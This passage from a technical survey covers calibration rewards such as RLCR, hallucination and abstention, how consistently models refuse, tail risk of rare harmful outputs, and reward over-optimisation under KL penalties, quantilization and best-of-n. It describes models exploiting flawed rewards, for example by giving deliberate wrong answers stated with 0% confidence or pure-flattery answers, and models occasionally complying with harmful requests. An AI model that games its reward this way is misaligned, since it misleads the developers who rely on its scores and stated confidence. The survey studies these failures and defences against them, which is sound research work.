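The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That score is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the three-answer example, the average score is 0.16 for answering A with 40% confidence, about 0.12 for answering B with 35% confidence, and −0.20 for answering A with 100% confidence.

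With RLCR, every sample still gives A, because A is the best answer every time. The model expresses its uncertainty only in the confidence it states. A model can therefore be well calibrated even when its final answer has no entropy.

A model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same incentive returns in a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score if the Brier term has a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt that has probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence gets zero. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the stated probability gives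 a deliberate mistake the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit such rewards on ordinary datasets.

To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives results on the original type of question and averages over six other benchmarks. The classifier is a second model they trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

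| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is at chance, which is consistent with claiming almost 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lost about one point of accuracy. On the other benchmarks, RLCR's ECE was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

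The base model's high ECE seems to conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues, who measured only 0.06 for the same model. However, the two papers used different tasks and apparently measured different kinds of confidence. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, while Hu and colleagues seem to have used its output probabilities. A base model's probabilities can be well calibrated even if the model is poor at describing them in words.

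Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The stated confidence was also useful for combining answers, since weighting each vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

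### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Later researchers report that RLCR makes models less accurate. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8% with RLCR, compared with 40.0% with GRPO. On a version of LiveCodeBench, it was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with GRPO. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tested RLCR on three models and found that it reduced accuracy on mathematics in all of them. Both groups were proposing a replacement for RLCR. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when RLCR replaces a reward for correctness alone.

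| Model | Training data | Tested by | Trained subject | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | RLCR's developers | −0.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | RLCR's developers | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Lee and Lee | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Lee and Lee | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | Lee and Lee | −7.4 | +1.7 |
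| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Ma and colleagues | −0.9 | not reported |

Most of the losses are small, and on unfamiliar tasks RLCR is ahead about half the time. In the last row, both models have to state their confidence. Ma and colleagues report a larger deficit for RLCR, partly because they compare it with a GRPO model that only answers the question. That model averages 60.4%, but its accuracy falls to 57.4% when it also has to state its confidence, so most of the deficit comes from this added requirement. RLCR scored below GRPO only on the two small AIME sets and above it on the other three benchmarks.

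Ma and colleagues argue that the loss of calibration is inherent in the method. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers tend to be right, the update that most improves accuracy works against the one that most improves calibration. The proof applies to a calibration target that compares average confidence with average accuracy, whereas RLCR scores each answer separately. RLCR's reward is never negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one.

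A more specific reason to expect some loss on hard problems is that RLCR rewards a right answer only slightly more than a wrong one when both state low confidence. If both state a confidence of q, their rewards differ by 2q. At a confidence of 5%, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group, which would offset this, but Damani and colleagues left out part of that step. An occasional success on a hard problem may therefore contribute little to training. None of these experiments isolates this effect.

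DCPO, the replacement from Ma and colleagues, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for how close the number is to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with how many answers in the group were right. DCPO averaged 60.8% on the mathematics benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When the researchers kept the new targets but stopped separating the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

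Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward does not favor truthful confidence, because it uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the target is an even blend of that accuracy and the correctness of each answer. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one, and the model earns the highest expected reward by always stating 85% instead of 70%. DCPO's good results suggest that this problem matters less in practice than in theory, at least on these benchmarks.

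Lee and Lee's RL-ARC asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. The reward penalises any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right. The distilled Llama model scored 56.7% on mathematics with RL-ARC, compared with 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with RLVR, and its ECE was lowest with RL-ARC.

Stated confidence also has an exploration problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that RLCR learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If a model writes 95% or 100% after every answer, it never receives the higher reward that 40% would have earned. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* instead reads confidence from a differentiable output of the model, which training can adjust directly without sampling numbers.

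### Invented answers and repeated errors

Semantic entropy measures agreement in meaning among sampled answers, so it needs no training and no stated confidence. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to find what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary and so change from one sample to the next. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three samples, so a detector would flag them.

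Another of their examples would be harder to catch. They asked the same model how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The right answer is 1. Semantic entropy is at most 0.69 nats for two distinct answers, compared with 2.30 for ten. If nine of the ten attempts had given the same number, the entropy would be 0.33, and a detector would probably accept the answer. Taking more samples would not help, because they would repeat the error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that consistent errors can escape any method based on agreement.

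Training can turn errors that semantic entropy detects into errors it misses. In the three-answer example, training on a right-or-wrong reward removes all the semantic entropy, although answer A is wrong just as often as before. The RLVR model that gave Yang the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts would also look nearly certain by this measure.

Catching an error that a model repeats across its samples requires outside information, such as a source to check against. RLCR uses such information during training, when it compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer matches the correct one. A model could therefore learn to state low confidence on a type of question it consistently gets wrong, even if it gives the same answer each time it is asked a given question.

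### Guessing and abstaining

A model can avoid inventing an answer by saying it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that, for statistical reasons, base models rarely do this, and that post-training then rewards guessing.

Their argument about base models starts from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can perform it, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the model's own text is at least

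2m − V/E − δ

where m is its error rate on the simpler task, V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and m is large for people whose birthdays follow from nothing else in the training data. In a special case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

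Pretraining usually makes δ small, so a calibrated base model has to make such errors. A model that always writes "I don't know" escapes the bound, but only because its output no longer resembles its training text. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones. Breadth therefore partly conflicts with avoiding errors even before post-training.

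Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess never scores less than abstaining, so a model that abstains when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They consider separate hallucination tests insufficient because the other benchmarks would still reward guessing.

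One scoring rule from their work sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with a 40% chance of being right would lose 1.4 points on average by answering and should abstain. With a threshold of 0.25, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so the same model should answer.

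Tan and colleagues show that this rule and RLCR are closely related. A model could take the test at every threshold from 0 to 1, answering whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence. If the test at threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the model's average score equals its reward under RLCR. RLCR trains a model for every threshold at once, so an operator can choose after training how cautious the system should be. A medical service, for example, might show only answers with a stated confidence above 95%.

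### Matching requested probabilities

Some requests call for a particular spread of answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) uses "calibration" to mean how closely a model's outputs follow a requested distribution. This is related to the shape calibration discussed under sampling settings. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width.

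One study compared two forms of training. The first draws numbers from the requested distribution and uses them as ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. The second calculates the correct probability of every next token and trains the model on those probabilities. Suppose the answers "1", "12" and "2" should have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" with a probability of 80%. After "1", the model should stop with a probability of 62.5% and write "2" with a probability of 37.5%. Training on exact probabilities gave similar results with about a tenth as many updates.

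Both methods reduced the sampling error of nearly every model, by a median factor of two to four, on 12 types of distribution that were not in the training data and on new settings of the 24 that were. The error is the average distance between the sampled numbers and where they should fall. For requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city, the training also increased the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability by a factor of ten to a hundred. However, some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

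Sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities suits a request for a random city but not a question with one correct answer. As in the three-answer example, a model that answers such a question by sampling is right less often than one that always gives the most likely answer. Baldelli and colleagues train only on requests where the goal is a spread of answers, so their method does not require a model to answer factual questions this way.

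## Consistent refusals and rare harmful outputs

Like a factual question, a request for help with fraud has a right response. A model that should refuse a request should refuse it every time, because one harmful answer may be all the user needs. The wording of the refusal can vary, but the decision to refuse or comply needs low entropy. Low entropy alone is not enough, because a model that refuses 99% of the time and one that complies 99% of the time have the same decision entropy, 0.056 nats.

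### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model changes its decision when given the same request again. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

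The table shows the share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label, first among the five answers at each temperature and then among all 20.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
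| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

Many of these changes are mild. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average over all 20 answers drops from 24.9% to 11.4%, so for just over half of the inconsistent requests the model only switched between refusing and partly complying. Consistency also varies by subject, and the models seem least consistent when it is unclear whether they should refuse. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers share a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

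A model's five answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where it always takes its most likely token. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) attributes this to rounding. The hardware processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In that paper's runs, only 12% to 58% of answers repeated exactly, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

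Some of the changes that Larsen counted are labelling mistakes. One wrong label in 20 is enough to make a request look inconsistent, so a judge that mislabelled 1% of answers at random would make 18% of consistent requests appear to change. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. When Larsen kept only the answers on which Claude and a second judge agreed, the share of inconsistent requests for two of the models dropped from 26.8% to 17.5%. The lower figure is not necessarily the better estimate. Judges tend to disagree about borderline answers, so this filter may also have removed real changes.

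Larsen also tested how well one answer predicts a model's usual decision. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, and Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. But the majority decision is the wrong measure for safety because it leaves out rare compliance. A model that complies with a request 5% of the time would still be classified as refusing it. If the chance of compliance were 1%, 20 samples would all be refusals 82% of the time.

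### Rare outputs in a billion requests

Tail risk is the probability of rare harmful outputs, and it matters because popular models answer so many requests. If a model produces a harmful output once in ten million requests, a service that handles a billion requests should expect about 100 of them. A developer who tests 10,000 samples before release has a 99.9% chance of seeing none ((1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000), and would need about 30 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion requests.

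Lowering the temperature can make a rare output much rarer. Suppose the top token begins a refusal, and the token that would begin a harmful answer has a logit 14 lower. At temperature t, its probability is exp(−14/t) times that of the top token.

| Temperature | Relative probability | Expected number in a billion draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 | 8 in ten million | 830 |
| 1.3 | 2 in 100,000 | 21,000 |
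| 2 | 9 in 10,000 | 910,000 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes the harmful opening about 400 times rarer, and top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove it. The reduction is this large only because the token's logit gap is so large. With a gap of 1, the same change lowers the relative probability only from 37% to 24%. An answer can also begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, so the temperature's effect on the whole answer can't be inferred from its effect on one token.

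Testing at a low temperature can therefore hide failures that users will see at a higher one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful queries. For each query, it compared one answer, generated by always taking the most likely token, with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

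| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with one answer per query, but they differ by 10 points after 10,000. A model judged these answers, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of queries as having a harmful answer even if there were none. False alarms probably don't explain most of the results, because the same judge flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo, which implies at most about one false alarm per 50,000 answers. The judge could err more often on other models' answers, though.

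Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) likewise found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that sampling more answers, and more varied ones, reveals failures that standard sampling misses. A developer may therefore want to sample widely during testing, even if the released model uses narrow sampling settings.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Developers cannot test a billion requests before release, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a smaller number. Each request has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse all of 1,000 test requests, yet the probability of a harmful answer could be one in a trillion for some and one in 10,000 for others. The method uses the highest of these probabilities to estimate the risk from requests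 that developers have not tested.

The method assumes that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases. If p is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. A test set of 1,000 requests can therefore be enough to predict that some requests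 would produce harmful answers fairly often, even if every test answer was safe.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would each respond with one particular sentence containing harmful instructions. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it went from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Fitting a bell curve to all the test values gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the new method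 did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A single sentence is only a convenient stand-in for harmful help, since the same instructions can take many forms. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with that word.

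The total risk can be high even if no single request is especially risky. If p is the probability that a given request produces a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all requests. For 10,000 requests that each have a probability of one in 10,000, that chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test requests to forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

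These forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, and real use involves even larger numbers of requests. They also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests, which fails if people change their requests in response to the model's refusals. Because the line depends on only ten values, a different random test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

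### Estimating small probabilities

Forecasts of this kind need the probability of a harmful answer to each test request, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to find it. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a different distribution and corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the model's probability of answer y, q(y) the probability under a version of the model altered to be less safe, and h(y) equal to 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others. Then

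Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

The left side is the probability of a harmful answer. The right side is an average over answers from the altered model, in which each harmful answer counts as p(y)/q(y).

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and its altered version does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely under the altered version, so each gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there's a 95% chance that none would be harmful.

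On the 313 harmful queries, estimates from importance sampling generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Below that probability, the ordinary estimates are too noisy to check against. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each behavior.

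Angell and colleagues then had another model rephrase 309 of the queries in 25 ways, without trying to get around the refusals. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. An exact estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

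Estimates that cover many wordings of a request are more useful. If a share F of queries has a probability of harm below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability at or above that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. If F is 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 queries. Estimates from 30% of the rephrased queries predicted this chance well for the other 70%.

Importance sampling can underestimate the probability of harmful answers in a way that is hard to notice from its own output. If a model gives two kinds of harmful answers and the altered version produces only one, the estimate will usually leave out the other. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods reproduce a model's real rare outputs. They sampled 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and chose 21 test cases, such as answers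 containing profanity, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. No method, including the type of altered model that Angell and colleagues use, was faithful while using little compute. Less faithful methods also gave less accurate probability estimates. Mixing the altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

This importance sampling method requires access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, so its accuracy on frontier systems is unknown.

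### When a consistent answer is harmful

When a model always picks its most likely next token, everyone who sends a query in the same words gets the same answer, apart from rounding differences. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 52 of the 313 queries when run this way, so every user who sent one of those queries would get harmful help, whereas random sampling would at least sometimes produce a refusal. Lowering the temperature makes the harmful answers to such queries more frequent, just as sharpening makes a wrong answer more frequent when it is the model's most likely one.

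Larsen's results also show that less consistent decisions are not always less safe. Decisions were least consistent at a temperature of 1, but full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly describes earlier research in which consistency was only weakly correlated with correctness on ordinary questions.

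Consistency makes failures easier to find. Suppose two models each receive the same 100 requests, with each request sent by 100 people. One model gives a harmful answer to every request 1% of the time, while the other always answers one request harmfully and refuses the other 99. Both should produce about 100 harmful answers. Testing each request once is certain to reveal the second model's fault, which the developer can then correct, but has a 37% chance of missing the first model's. This advantage depends on testing the right request in the right words, and the results on rewording show that this is hard to guarantee.

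### Choosing among several answers

Some systems generate several candidate answers and use a scorer to pick one. Variety among the candidates can make these systems safer, even though it is a fault in a model that answers only once. If each of eight independent candidates has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the scorer always picks a safe answer when there is one, the system returns a harmful answer only when all eight are harmful, about once in 100 million requests. If the eight candidates are copies of one answer, it returns a harmful answer 10% of the time.

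If the scorer rates harmful answers higher, perhaps because they look more helpful, variety makes a harmful output more likely. When each candidate has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of eight independent candidates is harmful is 57%, while eight copies of one candidate would keep the risk at 10%. Such a scorer can lead to reward hacking. Even a perfect scorer helps only when the model's answers to the same request vary, and the same is true of majority voting.

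*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems of this kind produce unsafe answers more often when their candidates are less varied. But the researchers also pushed the candidates towards compliance, so the result does not isolate the effect of diversity. A cleaner experiment would change the candidates' diversity while keeping the average share of harmful ones fixed.

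## Output spread and protection against a flawed reward

A scorer that overrates harmful answers does more lasting damage when it is used to train a model than when it is used to select among outputs, because each training update makes those answers more common. Most rewards used in post-training have some flaw of this kind. They are measurable proxies for what developers want, and a model can raise its score by exploiting the difference. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, which rewards both closeness to the reference model and some spread in outputs. Most of the evidence suggests that the closeness protects the model more than the spread does.

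A reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, so its errors should be largest on unusual ones. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this on answers that a model wrote during RLHF. They called an answer unfamiliar if it contained a token that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. To decide which answer was better, they used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. The original reward model picked the better answer in 75.9% of comparisons between familiar answers but only 58.1% between unfamiliar ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Unfamiliar answers also became more common as training continued.

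This leads to over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in 2022, also using a strong reward model in place of people. They found that true performance starts to fall once the KL divergence from the starting model grows too large, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Dai and colleagues add that larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem.

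### A rare exploit under a KL penalty

Suppose the reference model gives an exploit, such as an answer of pure flattery, with probability 0.001. The flawed reward scores it 5 and every ordinary answer 1. At the optimum derived earlier, the odds of the exploit are

(0.001/0.999) × exp(4/β)

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 75% |
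| 0.25 | 8.9 million | over 99.9% |

A model that always gave the exploit would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 1, the penalty would be 6.9 points, which outweighs the 4 extra points of reward. At β = 0.25, the penalty would be only 1.7 points, so the protection disappears over a fairly narrow range of β. Developers usually choose even lower values, although the effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward.

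The penalty limits good answers just as much. If the rare answer were an elegant proof that deserved its score of 5, the model would still give it only 5% of the time at β = 1.

### Familiar text or any spread

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus alone does not favour text that the reference model finds probable. Its optimum is therefore proportional to exp(reward/β) and does not depend on the reference probabilities. Suppose 1,000 sensible answers score 1, one exploit scores 5, and a million strings of nonsense score 0.

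| β | Sensible answers | Exploit | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

With a strong entropy bonus, the model produces nonsense, and with a weak one it exploits the flawed reward. No value of β gives the sensible answers more than about 1% probability. A KL penalty avoids the nonsense because the reference model almost never produces nonsense.

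Real training starts from a pretrained model and stops long before this optimum, but developers see the same tendency. *What Broke & Why* describes two runs in which an entropy bonus either failed to stop entropy collapse or made the model write incoherent noise, depending on the coefficient. The noise was itself a form of reward hacking, since it earned the bonus. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, found that entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and rose excessively when the data also contained code, even with the same coefficient.

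The size of the output space helps explain these failures. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that maximising entropy raises many near-zero probabilities and can push a model towards a uniform distribution, especially over long answers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) computes the entropy bonus over a reduced set of tokens so that it doesn't reward the most improbable ones.

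Entropy does offer some protection in theory. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that KL penalties and entropy bonuses both hedge against the worst change in the reward within a limited set. For entropy bonuses, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) describes this set as containing rewards that are not much lower than the training reward for any action. The guarantee therefore covers modest errors but may not cover an exploit that the training reward scores far too high.

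### Sampling from the top tenth

Quantilization, a method Jessica Taylor proposed and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, limits an exploit's probability regardless of how badly the reward overrates it. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's answers by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities, instead of maximising the score. No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. With q at 0.1, the exploit's probability can rise from 0.1% to at most 1%, however high the flawed reward scores it. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the exploit's odds grow exponentially with its score.

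In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates the guarantee in terms of hidden harm, meaning harm the reward leaves out. If the reference model causes an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer causes an average of at most k/q. For example, an average harm of 0.01 per answer could rise to 0.1 when q is 0.1. The guarantee requires that the reward never underrates an answer, though Carey extends it to rewards that underrate answers by a limited amount. With q = 0.1, the bound is also useless if the reference model produces the exploit 10% of the time, because the quantilizer could then produce it every time.

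Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, with human demonstrations as the reference. In all three, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They did somewhat worse than imitating the demonstrations on two tasks, and substantially better on the third only at q = 0.01. The method reliably avoided the worst exploits in these tests, but selecting demonstrations by a flawed score often didn't help.

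### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A model can then move a little probability to answers with very large errors, which raises the average reward a lot but barely increases the KL divergence.

For example, suppose a model increases the probability of errors above t to 10/t and keeps the relative probabilities of its other answers the same. This raises the average reward by at least about 10 points. The table gives the KL divergence for two error distributions.

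| Threshold t | New probability of errors above t | Heavy tail, 1/t² | Light tail, exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain 10 points with almost no increase in KL divergence. Its true quality need not improve, because 99.99% of its answers come from the original distribution. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality at the optimum grows without bound as β approaches zero.

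Their tests suggest that current reward models are closer to the second case. They examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But errors are probably not independent of quality, so the favourable proof may not apply either. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

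A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 used in RLVR, prevents this particular failure but not ordinary reward hacking. The exploit in the earlier example scores only 5, yet it still dominates the model's outputs when β is small.

### Selection by a flawed scorer

Best-of-n selection samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an exploit only if that exploit is among the samples, so the probability of returning it is at most n times its reference probability. With ten samples and a reference probability of 0.001, the limit is 1%, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

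Increasing n weakens the limit and adds less and less real quality. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the scorer measures it perfectly, but the exploit, which is worth 0, always gets the top score.

| Samples | Chance of returning the exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
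| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. When it rises and then falls, as here, there is a single best n.

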